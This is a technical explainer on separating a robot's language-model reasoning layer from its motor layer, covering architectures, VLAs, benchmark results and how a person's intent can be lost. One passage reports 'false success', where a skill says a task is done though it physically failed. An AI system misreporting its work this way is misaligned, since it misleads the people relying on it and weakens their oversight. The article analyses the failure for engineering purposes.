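# Separating reasoning from movement in robots, and how it affects following human intent

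## What it means to separate a robot's thinking from its movement

Robots that take requests in ordinary language have to work out what a person wants and also move. Since about 2022, many builders have given these two jobs to separate systems. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, interprets the request, while the robot's own software and motors handle the movement.

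The *reasoning layer* interprets a request and decides what the robot should do. It is usually a language model that can also read images. The *motor layer* is everything that turns a command into motion, from ready-made movements and learned movement programs down to the joint controllers and motors. The *interface* between them is the set of commands the reasoning layer can send and the observations and results it gets back.

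Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes a small working example. The company's engineers connected Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, to Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model that takes in images and text, and used the system to tidy a living room. The model had tools for going to a location, taking a picture, identifying objects, grasping an object and putting it somewhere else. Each tool was a short script that turned the model's request into calls to Spot's existing software and returned a sentence such as "I picked up the object". Spot's software controlled walking and arm motion throughout. The model could act only through the tools, which the engineers consider an advantage because it keeps the robot predictable.

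*Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes the interface as a pair, $\mathcal{I} = (\mathcal{C}, \mathcal{R})$, where $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of messages going down to the motor layer and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set coming back up. In the paper's system, a downward message contains a label for the kind of movement (reach, grasp, pull) and a short instruction naming the object and the desired effect. The main upward message is a number between 0 and 1 that measures progress on the current command only, so a value near 1 for "grasp the plate" doesn't indicate whether the table is clear.

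### One request, from words to motion

Suppose a wheeled robot with one arm is in a kitchen. The table has two plates, a glass, a newspaper and two mugs on it. The blue mug is half full of coffee and is by the chair where someone has just finished breakfast. The white mug is empty, with a dried ring at the bottom. The person gets up and says, "Clear the table but leave my coffee."

The reasoning layer receives those words and a camera image. It must work out which mug is "my coffee", where the dishes should go, and whether clearing the table includes the newspaper. A sensible reading is that the plates, the glass and the white mug go to the counter by the sink, and the blue mug stays where it is with the coffee still in it. Whether to move the newspaper is unclear, so it might be worth asking. The person didn't say not to break the plates or stack them on the floor, but obviously wants neither.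 The *intent* is everything the person wants to happen, including what they left unsaid but can fairly expect.

The reasoning layer then issues commands one at a time: go to the table, pick up the nearer plate, put it down on the counter. Each command calls a *skill*, a ready-made movement that the reasoning layer can request by name. To pick up the plate, the motor layer locates it, brings the gripper to its rim, closes the fingers and lifts, while the joint controllers keep correcting the motors. The reasoning layer receives the result and chooses the next command, and the cycle repeats for each object. At the end, the robot announces that the table is clear.

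### Sense-plan-act, subsumption and three layers

Dividing a robot this way is much older than language models. Gat (1998), who built several of the early robots, recounts their history in *On Three-Layer Architectures*. Until the mid-1980s, most researchers used a sense-plan-act design. A sensing system built a model of the world, a planner used that model and a goal to make a plan, and an execution system carried out the plan, with information flowing only in that direction. Researchers put nearly all their effort into modelling and planning because execution looked easy by comparison.

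This approach failed in two ways. Planning took so long that the world could change before the plan was ready. And when one step had an unexpected outcome, the robot carried on with the next steps even though they no longer fit the situation. Gat calls the symptom "running researcher syndrome", after the people who had to chase a robot to reach its emergency stop button. In the kitchen, a robot of this kind that dropped the first plate would still drive to the counter and make the movements for setting it down.

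In the usual design, a robot could not run until sensing, planning and motor control all existed. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) instead built one complete, simple behaviour and stacked others on top. Level 0 avoids contact with objects, level 1 wanders about, level 2 heads for distant places that look reachable, and so on up to level 7, which reasons about how objects behave. A higher level takes control by replacing signals inside a lower one, which otherwise keeps running. Brooks called this a *subsumption* architecture, and it needed no central planner that everything else had to wait for.

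Subsumption robots were soon moving quickly around laboratories while sense-plan-act robots were still computing. The most ambitious subsumption robot, Herbert, was built to fetch soda cans from offices, but Gat knew of no record of it ever completing a retrieval flawlessly. One likely reason is that the upper levels of the controller connected directly to the internals of the lower ones, so a small change near the bottom could force a redesign of the whole controller.

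Tooth, a small robot from 1989, kept the layers but had the upper ones pass input or advice to the lower ones rather than override them. It collected styrofoam cups and took them to a light-bulb beacon, and it ran dozens of trials without failing. But nobody could give Tooth a different task without rewriting its control program, and a robot like that has no way to take a request.

James Firby's 1989 thesis contains the earliest description of the design that solved this, and at least three groups, including Gat's, arrived at similar versions at about the same time. In Gat's terms, a *controller* links sensors to motors in fast loops and keeps almost no memory. A *sequencer* picks which behaviour the controller should run at each moment and keeps track of what has already happened. A *deliberator* does the slow work, such as planning a route. All three run at once, so the robot keeps avoiding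 obstacles while the deliberator is still planning. Gat also wanted the controller to "fail cognizantly". Since no algorithm on a real robot always works, the controller should at least detect every failure so that the layers above can respond.

Gat's case study describes Alfred, a robot that had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it at a 1993 robot contest. Alfred had a map but didn't know its starting position. It found a wall, followed it, and matched the sequence of turns against the map until only one position fitted. Then it searched the places where the pot might be. Alfred was the only robot to complete the event, but it had no sensor that could detect a coffeepot, so someone had to tell it when the pot was nearby. One programmer had also spent three days turning the contest's tasks into code, so a person had interpreted the tasks before the robot moved. Today's reasoning layer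 does that programmer's work anew for each request.

### What a language model, a policy and a VLA take in and put out

A language model takes in text and puts out text. A vision-language model takes in images as well. Neither produces movement.

A *policy* does. It is a program, usually a learned one, that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write a policy that also takes instructions as

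$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t],$$

where $I_t$ stands for the camera images at time $t$, $\ell_t$ for the instruction, and $q_t$ for the robot's own state, such as its joint positions. The output $A_t$ is a short run of upcoming actions.

A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a policy of this kind that begins as a vision-language model. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) introduced the term and the first example in *RT-2*. They took models that could already answer questions about pictures and trained them further, on a mixture of web data and recordings of robots at work, to also answer questions about what action a robot should take to do a task. The answer is a string of eight whole numbers. One signals whether to stop, three shift the gripper in space, three rotate it, and the last sets how far it opens. Each number except the stop signal takes one of 256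 values.

The arm makes that small movement, the camera takes a new image, and the model answers the same question again. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, estimates that one task might need dozens of rounds. In that task, the robot had to move a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, which was alongside pictures of two other celebrities. It succeeded, although Swift appeared nowhere in its robot training data. The model had learned who Swift is from the web and how to move a can from the recordings.

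RT-2 was slow. Its largest version, with 55 billion parameters, ran in a data centre and sent commands over a network one to three times a second. The delay between an observation and the command that responds to it is the *latency*, and a robot that has to balance or catch a slipping plate needs it to be short.

### System 2, System 1 and System 0

Builders of humanoid robots have mostly dealt with latency by running a large, slow network alongside a small, fast one. They borrowed the names for the two from psychology. The textbook chapter *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control* summarises Daniel Kahneman's account, in which System 1 is fast and automatic and System 2 is slow and deliberate.

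Figure's *Helix*, a 2025 model for the company's humanoids, follows the scheme closely. System 2 is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters that runs seven to nine times a second. It takes in images, the robot's state and a command in words, and condenses them into a list of numbers called a *latent vector*. System 1 has 80 million parameters. It takes in the latent vector and its own fresh images, and outputs targets for the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second. Each System 2 output therefore guides about 25 System 1 commands.

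About a year later, Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* added System 0, an even smaller network that sits below System 1 and has 10 million parameters. It reads the state of the joints and the motion of the body, and sends commands to the actuators 1,000 times a second. This keeps the robot balanced while it follows System 1's targets, which now cover the legs too. System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

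System 2 roughly corresponds to the reasoning layer, and Systems 1 and 0 to the motor layer. But the labels describe speed and don't imply that the layers are separate. Figure trained Helix's System 2 and System 1 together, using errors in the movement to adjust both networks. That training determined what the latent vector means, and an engineer cannot inspect the vector to check whether it includes "leave the blue mug."

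### Three designs

It is more useful to distinguish systems by what the reasoning part sends to the movement part, and whether a person could read it. Kadam and Parsa sort current systems into three patterns along these lines.

| Design | What passes from reasoning to movement | Readable by a person? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully separate layers | A named skill, a sentence or a path | Yes | Spot with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
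| Two layers trained together | Latent features | No | Helix, GR00T N1 |
| Single model | Nothing; one network does both | No | RT-2 |

When the layers are fully separate, a builder can swap either one. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, present Google's current reasoning model this way, as a high-level brain that hands motor execution to any VLA or to whatever navigation software a developer declares as a tool. The extreme case is *direct control*, where the reasoning layer itself sets gripper motions or motor forces, with no skill or learned policy in between. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, imagines a general-purpose language model in the cloud controlling a robot body like a puppeteer. Isola expects many trials of the idea this year but concedes that such robots still perform far worse than dedicated systems.

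Like Helix, GR00T N1 is a jointly trained design. Its vision-language model runs at 10 Hz and its action module at 120 Hz (NVIDIA, 2025, *GR00T N1*).

RT-2 shows that combining reasoning and movement in a single model can take only a small change. Google's earlier PaLM-E wrote English commands such as "move the blue block to the left", and a smaller model on the robot converted them into motion. According to Lee, the RT-2 team deleted the smaller model and trained the large one to do its job. Brohan and colleagues did this because, in the separated design, the low-level controllers gain nothing from what the large model has learned from the web.

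Knowing that a robot "uses a VLA" does not settle which design it has, because some real products can be used in either. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a VLA and a reasoning model together. Given "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf", the VLA can walk a humanoid over and do the task as a single model. When the same VLA runs under the reasoning model, it serves as a motor layer. Its successor, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced on November 10, can also be used both ways.

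For fully separate layers, Kadam and Parsa split the policy into two steps, one that chooses a message and one that turns the message into actions:

$$(\ell_t,\, I_{0:t}) \xrightarrow{\ \text{high}\ } z_t, \qquad (z_t,\, q_t,\, I_t) \xrightarrow{\ \text{low}\ } A_t$$

Here $z_t$ is the message that crosses the interface. The person's instruction, $\ell_t$, is an input to the high-level part only. The low-level part gets images, joint positions and $z_t$, so the instruction can affect the motors only through $z_t$. If $z_t$ is "pick up the far plate", the camera may show a blue mug in the way, but nothing marks it as the one object on the table that matters. Some designs give the low-level part another route to the instruction. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) examines one in which the part that executes the plan also has access to the planner's image and language input.

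### A perfect movement and no coffee

A robot's reasoning layer might decide that "my coffee" is the white mug and send a command to pick up the blue one. The arm lifts the blue mug without spilling, sets it down by the sink and returns a success message, but the person comes back to find their coffee gone. The body can execute a command perfectly and still fail the person who asked. The central question about robots that separate reasoning from movement is how often this happens and what prevents it. The relevant measure is *intent-following*, which is how often the physical outcome matches the person's intent rather than the literal command.

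Intent can go missing in four places. To the person in the kitchen they may look identical, but each needs a different repair.

The white-mug mistake happened during *interpretation*, when the reasoning layer misunderstood what the person wanted. Later stages are unlikely to catch this kind of mistake. Some builders add a *validator*, a check outside the reasoning layer that allows or blocks each command before it reaches the motors, but most validators would let the robot move a mug to a counter because doing so is safe.

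In a *translation* failure, the idea is right but the command does not convey it. "Pick up the mug" does not specify which mug when there are two on the table. The interface may also be unable to express "and keep your elbow away from the blue one". Boston Dynamics engineers working on Spot had a mild form of this problem in the other direction, when short tool descriptions like "take a picture" did not produce the behaviour they expected. They had to explain, for instance, that the front cameras are too low to be useful for raised surfaces.

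*Execution* fails when the robot moves wrongly despite a correct command. The plate slips, or the forearm knocks the coffee onto the floor as the robot reaches for the glass. A learned policy can also depart from the command. Lei and colleagues point out that VLAs sometimes follow what the scene suggests rather than the instruction. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* also reports a misalignment between the planner and the executor in layered VLAs, so the movement may not match the plan even when the plan is good.

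The last place is *reporting*. If the gripper closes on air but the skill returns "picked up", the reasoning layer plans its next step as if the plate were no longer on the table. This is a *false success*, in which the system reports a task as done although the physical result did not occur. The old sense-plan-act failure recurs here even though the robot receives feedback, because the feedback is wrong. Hansen and Xu rank knowing when a task is done among the hardest problems in robotics. Even accurate messages can together give a false report. A robot can correctly report "object placed on counter" four times while a plate is still on the table and a blue mug is standing by the sink.

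## Deciding whether to separate them

Separating reasoning from movement makes sense only if the gains outweigh two drawbacks. The reasoning layer has to send commands to the movement layer, and a person's intent can be lost in that step, which a single model doesn't have. The robot also often has to wait for a large model to produce its output.

### The case for a separate reasoning layer

The boldest version of the case is the "robot-use agent" that Isola described in September 2026. Language models already use calculators, web search and computers as tools, and Isola treats the robot as another tool. The robot's software would only have to send sensor readings to the model and accept actuator commands from it.

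Most robot AI now runs on the robot itself, in a model that engineers have customised for that type of body, so each deployment takes substantial work. If a cloud model controlled robots instead, it might control a car as easily as a factory arm, and a software update could add intelligence to an existing machine. Isola's claim is mainly about how fast intelligence would spread across robots, and much less about how well any one robot would perform.

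A cloud model can also be far larger than one on a robot. According to Understanding Robots, a robotics publication, the largest VLAs in wide use have about 15 billion parameters, while estimates for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra run to trillions. VLAs stay small because they have to run quickly. Physical Intelligence's π0, with 3.3 billion parameters, takes 73 milliseconds to produce one second of movement. Because they are small, VLAs have less of the general knowledge that Google's SayCan drew on in 2022, when it used a language model to plan the steps for cleaning up a spill. Such a model knows enough to choose a rag for the job over a placemat.

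Another problem is that training a vision-language model on robot actions often badly damages its ability to reason, as Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, a Google DeepMind study. The training recordings are also mostly short, so the resulting VLA has little experience of long tasks. A separate reasoning layer never goes through that training, so it keeps its ability to reason.

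Another claimed benefit of separation is quick upgrades, but the evidence is mixed. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics-ER 2 beat its predecessor, ER 1.6, at directing a robot's tools with each of three motor layers: a VLA on a real robot, a VLA in simulation, and a person operating the robot remotely. But when Hu and colleagues kept the VLA fixed and replaced the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the much more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, success on long tasks fell from 58% to 53%. Letting Flash-Lite reason before it answered had a larger effect, raising its success rate from 49% to 58%. They suspect that most robot benchmarks don't require more knowledge than a small model has. A larger model might matter more for a task like using an unfamiliar coffee machine.

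One reasoning layer can serve many robot bodies because it needs only a description of each body's tools. But VLAs are also getting easier to adapt to new bodies. Parada reports that Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a small VLA that runs on the robot, adapts to a new two-armed body in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples.

Separating reasoning from movement lets people read a robot's decisions, which is the gain that matters most to someone judging the robot, though Isola's essay doesn't mention it. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, contrasts the inspectable programs some robots run with VLAs, whose abilities are stored in frozen weights. Kadam and Parsa also list lower transparency as a problem with end-to-end VLAs. Zhou, Chai and colleagues argue in *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of software agents, that many of the largest gains in reliability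 came from moving memory and procedures out of the model into structures that people can inspect and reuse. In the kitchen, a log entry reading "pick up the blue mug" exposes the mistake before the gripper closes, while with a single model the first sign is the arm moving toward the coffee.

### Brooks's objection and the cost of an interface

In essays published around 1990, Rodney Brooks drew a general argument from his subsumption robots. A sense-plan-act robot reasons about a simplified description of the world, such as a list of objects and their positions. Brooks thought this skipped the hard part of working out what matters in a messy scene, which depends on what the body is doing at the time. The description also goes out of date, whereas the robot can always sense the world again. He therefore wanted many tight links between sensing and acting, with no central description in between.

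A command like "pick up the far plate" leaves out that the plate's rim is wet and that the handle of the blue mug sticks out over it. The robot may discover these details only while reaching.

Part of the objection has weakened, because today's reasoning layers take in camera images and nobody has to write the scene description by hand. But images alone don't seem to be enough. In tests by Hu and colleagues, a reasoning layer with only camera images succeeded on 39% of long tasks. Asking the model to describe the picture in words first gave 36%, adding the outlines of objects gave 48%, and adding information from the simulator about which objects were touching gave 52%. A real robot would need something like touch sensors to get the contact information. These results support Brooks's worry that the reasoning layer is too far from the physical situation, although a builder could keep the layers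 separate and send more information up through the interface.

Information can also get lost between reasoning and movement. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* measures this in a system built from π0.5, a later VLA in the π0 family. A planner writes waypoints, each containing a target joint position, a gripper state and a duration. An executor, which also sees the images and the instruction, turns each waypoint into movement. The experimenters replaced the target position with the arm's current position, which erased the spatial part of the plan. This changed the movement only 0.6% as much as redrawing the random noise that the executor starts from, and task success hardly changed.

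This happens because of how the executor is trained. If the images and the instruction already determine the right movement in every training example, the executor can reach a low error without learning to use the waypoint. A person reading this planner's output would have seen a sensible plan, but that plan had almost no effect on where the arm moved. Readable commands are therefore useful for oversight only if the motor layer depends on them. After the experimenters changed the executor and its training to strengthen that dependence, erasing the target cut success by 7.4 percentage points.

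The same experiments give a rough comparison with a single model. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, π0.5's developers reported an average success rate of 96.85% without the added planner. The first layered version scored 96.70%, and the version with the corrected executor scored 98.45%. Layering raised the success rate only once the plan affected the movement. On three tasks with a real two-armed robot, the layered versions had similar success rates.

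The robot also had to wait for its plans. The first version took 1,094 milliseconds to write a plan, longer than the robot needed to carry out the segment the plan specified, so the arms stood still for 71% of the running time. Writing a whole waypoint at once cut planning to 125 milliseconds and reduced the time the arms stood still to 34%.

Running the reasoning layer in the cloud also creates network problems. Zeyu Shen, a Princeton PhD student whom Understanding Robots interviewed, expects robots to need a small local model in case the connection drops, because Astra is far too large to run on board. Isola concedes that internet delays and lower reliability are limits for now, and notes that a robot that accepts commands from the cloud may also be vulnerable to hackers.

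### The hope for one large model

Some researchers expect that separating reasoning from movement will become unnecessary. Chong Zhang, a PhD student at ETH Zurich, told Understanding Robots that one large model could plausibly do both well. This could happen if general models become good enough at moving robots. GPT-6 Astra can already set gripper positions directly, though it pauses for seconds between moves.

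Robot models could also become more general. In August 2026 the startup Generalist asked its GEN-1.5 model to put a block in a bowl covered with a piece of paper, and the robot removed the paper first without being told to. Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, takes results like this as evidence that generalisation now comes from physical data as well as from language training. The robot inferred a small thing the person left unsaid, which is what the reasoning layer is supposed to do. Interpreting "leave my coffee" is much harder, but if this ability keeps growing, broad knowledge becomes a weaker reason to separate reasoning from movement.

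Some models already put explicit reasoning inside the VLA. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists OneTwoVLA and Gemini Robotics 1.5 among the models that combine reasoning with generating actions.

Hu and colleagues grant that a perfect VLA would make a separate planner almost pointless, but they expect VLAs to become very reliable on short commands while remaining poor at long or indirect ones. To simulate such a VLA, they wrote a controller that almost perfectly carries out any command it can parse and does nothing otherwise. With their full reasoning layer on top, the robot completed about 95% of a set of hard, long tasks. When they removed parts of that layer, such as the scene description or the memory, success could fall to nearly zero. So better movement alone doesn't remove the need for a reasoning layer. The disagreement is about whether VLAs will learn to handle long and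 indirect requests.

### Training both layers together

Jointly trained designs such as Figure's Helix and NVIDIA's GR00T N1 are meant to provide both benefits. Helix can reasonably be classified as either integrated or hierarchical. The survey *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models* (2025) calls it a fully integrated VLA, while Hu and colleagues list it among the hierarchical systems.

According to Carnegie Mellon University's *System Implementation*, the slow part of the later GR00T N1.5 turns images and language into a vector. The vector goes to a diffusion transformer, a network that produces the joint actions by gradually refining random noise.

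When the layers are trained together, errors in the movement can change the message. If one way of describing a grasp leads to dropped plates, training adjusts the vector passed between the layers until it carries something more useful, and the vector isn't limited to what fits in a sentence. Separately trained layers don't get this correction. Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that in *Hi Robot*, their layered system with plain-language commands, each layer reflects the other's abilities only through the training examples, and they name closer coupling as future work.

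Training the layers together gives the builder less control. Swapping in a better reasoning model requires retraining the system, and a validator has no readable command to block. Joint training also doesn't ensure that the reasoning layer's message affects the robot's movement. In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, the planner and executor were parts of one coupled model, but the executor still made almost no use of the target positions.

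Jointly trained systems can do substantial household work. Figure tested Helix 2.5 in 30 homes that were new to the robot, having it tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that it completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model that had not trained on Figure's dataset of human behaviour. The two models differed only in that training, so the comparison doesn't show whether joint training works better than separate layers. The robots had practised these chores elsewhere, and according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, Figure used a fixed version of the system for each task. The trials therefore measured how well three known chores transfer to new homes, and tested very little of the robot's ability to interpret a request.

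### How Google DeepMind divides the work

When Google DeepMind's two July 2026 models run together, they communicate in language. Gemini Robotics ER 2 talks with the person, observes the room, plans the steps and tracks progress. Gemini Robotics 2 turns each step into movement, and Parada reports that it can control a hand with 22 degrees of freedom well enough to tie knots.

ER 2 receives a continuous stream of video, audio and text. It calls the VLA for the first step and keeps monitoring the video while the robot moves. It can order a retry if the step fails, and otherwise moves on. Hansen and Xu emphasise that ER 2 can plan what comes next while the robot is still acting, and that a streaming connection avoids pauses for reasoning. Parada says these tasks last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. ER 2 must also stop the robot when a person comes too close, which Google tests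 separately.

When ER 2 launched, it was available to developers, but the VLA was available only to early-access partners. Most outside builders who wanted Google's reasoning layer therefore had to supply their own motor layer, as with Spot.

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) traces how the ER models grew from reasoning models into orchestrators of VLAs. It treats such models as candidates to be judged by how well the whole system works. A high score on questions about images doesn't establish that the robot will leave the right mug on the table.

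### Hi Robot against a flat policy

Physical Intelligence's Hi Robot is an early direct test of separation on open-ended requests. Its reasoning layer turns camera images and the person's words into a short command, such as "pick up one slice of bread", which the π0 VLA carries out. The reasoning layer produces a new command every second, or immediately if the person speaks. Both layers start from the same 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, so the reasoning layer has no size advantage.

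Shi and colleagues trained the reasoning layer on recordings of people operating the robots, cut into skills of one to three seconds. Few recordings come with realistic requests, so they asked another vision-language model to invent some. Given an image and the label "pick up the lettuce", it might write "Can you add some lettuce for me?" The invented requests included constraints, corrections, and things the robot should not do.

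The tests covered clearing tables, making sandwiches and fetching groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. An evaluator who didn't know which method was running recorded two scores. Instruction accuracy is the share of the reasoning layer's commands that fit both the request and the scene. Task progress is the share of objects that end up in the right place or arrangement.

Hi Robot outperformed the same π0 policy running alone, called a *flat* policy. The flat policy tended to revert to its usual behaviour and pick up everything in sight, even when the person had asked for only part of the job. It also failed to react to corrections during the task, such as "leave the rest".

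A second flat policy was also trained on the invented requests. This is the most informative comparison because it separates the effect of layering from that of extra data. Hi Robot still did better. The flat policy often went back to clearing all the items, while Hi Robot checked the request again each time it chose a command.

Hi Robot's instruction accuracy was over 40% higher on average with its own reasoning layer than with GPT-4o, a much larger general model that hadn't trained on the robot data. GPT-4o often lost track of what was happening once the robot started moving, and one of its commands was to pick up a "bermuda triangle". When a human expert chose the commands, the same VLA executed them almost flawlessly, so most of the failures came from reasoning. Builders can also replace the reasoning layer with a person to see how much the motor layer can do. To test the reasoning layer,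 they can replace the motor layer with a person operating the robot by remote control, as Google did with ER 2.

The instruction accuracy scores need some caution, and task progress is the fairer measure. A flat policy issues no commands, so the evaluator had to guess its intention from its movements, and that may also have made it easy to tell which kind of system was running. Shi and colleagues also trained a separate reasoning layer for each kind of task, so the experiment doesn't establish that a single layer could handle all three kinds. They suggest that two models aren't essential, because one model could play both roles, switching between them when it runs.

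### A larger test in 2026

Hu and colleagues ran a bigger comparison in 2026, mostly in simulation with a two-armed robot. They used short tasks, long tasks and tasks with indirect instructions, such as "Put the sourest fruit in the bowl". Each category had five tasks, with 200 trials per task and a two-minute limit per trial. All three setups used the same VLA and received the same request.

The flat setup passed the request straight to the VLA. The basic layered setup added a reasoning layer that chose commands from raw images at fixed intervals, with no memory and no reasoning before each answer. The best layered setup let the model reason before answering and gave it a text description of the scene and lessons from earlier attempts. It also used a success detector to decide when to issue the next command.

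| Test | VLA alone | Basic layers | Best layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 69.6% | 69.6% | 78.2% |
| Long tasks | 25.3% | 40.6% | 67.1% |
| Indirect instructions | 50.9% | 66.5% | 80.9% |
| Real robot, fruits placed correctly | 3 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Different models and benchmark | 43.3% | 70.0% | 83.8% |

Basic layering made no difference on short tasks. It helped on long tasks, but improving the reasoning layer and its interface helped more than adding the layers had. A builder who tries a quick version and finds it disappointing therefore hasn't learned much about layered design.

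The simulated results somewhat overstate how well the best setup works, because its scene descriptions and success detector used contact information from the simulator. The real-robot version used object outlines from the camera images instead and still placed 12 fruits on plates of matching colour, though over only five trials. The last row of the table comes from a repeat with Qwen3-VL models as the reasoning layer, π-family VLAs and adapted LIBERO tasks, with 150 trials for each of three tasks. This repeat makes it unlikely that the pattern is specific to Google's models.

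The flat setup had no extra model and no extra training, so this comparison tests whether it is worth adding a reasoning layer above a VLA you already have. For long or indirect requests, it clearly is. The comparison does not test whether a single model with the same total resources would do worse. The second flat policy in the Hi Robot experiment is closer to a test of that.

### HomeBody and the missing VLA

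*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a project from Stanford and Caltech, goes further than these systems and removes the VLA. The researchers ask whether a learned VLA is still necessary between a strong reasoning model and a robot's skills. They connected GPT-6 Astra to a Unitree G1 humanoid and gave it skills for navigating, picking up and placing objects, and using drawers.

The robot first explores a kitchen it has never seen, with Astra choosing where to look. Astra then builds a simulated copy of the room from the recordings, and the system uses stored images and positions to find things out of view. In one task, a person asked for their medicine and told the robot to throw out a bad carton along the way. The robot used its stored images to find the right drawer, opened it, handed over the medicine and discarded the carton. The other task was to gather coffee bags in the middle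 of the kitchen and throw away spoiled milk and juice.

The interface is narrow. Leiphone's *GPT-6 丝滑「上身」宇树 G1，斯坦福把机器人控制链封装成了一套「专属 API」*, a Chinese trade-press account, reports that the command to pick something up contains a point in the camera image and a choice of hand. Local software separates the object from its background, estimates its depth, plans a grasp and checks the arm's whole path for collisions. It keeps correcting the reach from new images. If the hand closes on nothing, the skill tries another grasp or moves the robot, up to a set number of attempts, before reporting the failure to Astra.

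Arm and hand commands go out 250 times a second and the whole-body controller updates 50 times a second, while Astra takes seconds. The whole-body controller was built partly with reinforcement learning, so HomeBody still uses some learned movement even though it has removed the VLA.

Huh and colleagues present these two tasks as demonstrations, without a trial count, a success rate or a control condition. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* reports that both took place in one laboratory kitchen, that the robot stands still between actions while Astra reasons, and that its finger motors overheat in long use. The demonstrations show that the arrangement can work, but not how often it does or whether a VLA in the middle would have helped. To find out, someone would have to run the same requests many times with the same version of Astra, both with these skills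 and with a VLA.

The design also limits Astra to the skills in its library, and more trials won't change that. Astra can combine those skills in new ways, but as Leiphone points out, it can't produce a reliable wiping motion if the library has no skill for wiping. If someone asks it to clear the table and wipe it down afterwards, it can do only the first part reliably until someone builds a wiping skill.

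### Task, speed and risk

A VLA alone makes sense for short requests that resemble its training data. In tests by Hu and colleagues, basic layering did not improve results on such requests, and Shi and colleagues note that they can go straight to the VLA. A separate reasoning layer becomes worthwhile when requests are long or indirect, are likely to change partway through, or contain exceptions, even one as simple as "Clear the table but leave my coffee." The reasoning layer needs a motor layer that responds to different wordings, though, because a VLA that handles only a few fixed phrases can't make use of its instructions. Tasks that depend on subtle contact, such as folding towels, favour a learned policy over a fixed set of skills, with or without a separate reasoning layer.

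Separate layers also work best when the scene doesn't change while the reasoning layer runs. Hu and colleagues tested only static scenes and assumed that latency wasn't critical, so their large gains may not carry over to a moving conveyor belt or a kitchen with a child running through it. Hi Robot produces a new command every second and Astra takes several seconds, while the slow half of Helix updates its vector several times a second. Joint training or a single model has the advantage when the request has to shape movement from moment to moment. A builder who keeps the layers separate has to put urgent constraints, such as keeping the forearm away from the blue mug, into the motor layer in advance, because a reminder from the cloud would arrive too late to prevent a collision.

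Separate layers with readable commands suit high-stakes work, because a person or a validator can stop a wrong command before the robot moves. The builder should first change or erase some commands and check that the movement changes too, as *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* did. If the reasoning layer runs in the cloud, the robot also needs a safe local behaviour for when the connection fails, especially if it might be carrying something hot. Where mistakes do little harm and the job rarely changes, reading each command is less useful, and a single model has no interface to maintain.

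## Choosing how detailed the commands should be

After separating reasoning from movement, a builder has to decide how much of the movement the reasoning layer should specify. It could set a force for every motor many times a second, or it could send "pick up the far plate" and leave the rest to a VLA. Detailed commands require the reasoning layer to know more about the body and respond more often. Coarse commands are easier to issue, but any part of a request they can't express won't affect how the robot moves.

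Most current systems use one or more of five levels.

| Level | Example command | What the reasoning layer must know | When it must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor forces | A turning force for each leg joint | How the body responds to gravity and contact | Tens of times a second |
| Gripper motions | Move 6 cm left and 10 cm down, then close | Where things are in space, precisely | After each motion |
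| Written control code | A program that finds each plate and plans a grasp | Which functions exist and what could go wrong | Once, before the program runs |
| Named skills | `pick_up("far plate")` | What each skill does and when it applies | After each skill |
| Plain-language subtasks | "pick up the far plate" | Which phrasings the VLA responds to | After each step, or about once a second |

### What each level can express

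If the reasoning layer commands *motor forces*, it could in principle produce any movement the body can make, including setting a glass down softly. But a legged robot starts to fall if the next command is late. The commands are also only a stream of numbers, so nobody could recognize a request like "leave my coffee" by reading them.

With *gripper motions*, ordinary geometry software works out the joint angles. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, used a command with 14 numbers, seven for each arm. Three set the gripper's position, three its angle and one how far it opens, and the model names only the numbers it wants to change. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, used relative motions instead. For each arm $k$ at turn $t$, the model outputs

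$$a_t^k = (\Delta p_t^k,\ \Delta q_t^k,\ g_t^k,\ M_t^k),$$

where $\Delta p$ is a shift in metres, $\Delta q$ a rotation, $g$ the gripper opening and $M$ a limit on how many control steps the motion may take. Commands like these can express where the gripper goes, how it turns and, through a series of short moves, which route it takes. Neither version has a number for force, so "put it down gently" has no direct translation.

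With *written control code*, the model writes a program, which runs at whatever speed the robot needs. Code handles conditions well. "Every dish except the blue mug" takes one line, which a person can read before the robot moves. But the model usually isn't involved while the program runs, so the code has to cover every difficulty in advance. It also depends on ready-made functions for finding objects and planning grasps. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* describes CaP-X, in which Nvidia and three universities tested how well twelve leading models write robot programs. None matched the reliability of human-written programs in a single attempt, and even the best failed without building blocks designed by people. Techniques such as extra computation at run time closed the gap.

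*Named skills* give the reasoning layer several seconds between commands, but their arguments limit what it can specify. HomeBody's pick-up command, for instance, has no argument for a warning about a neighbouring object.

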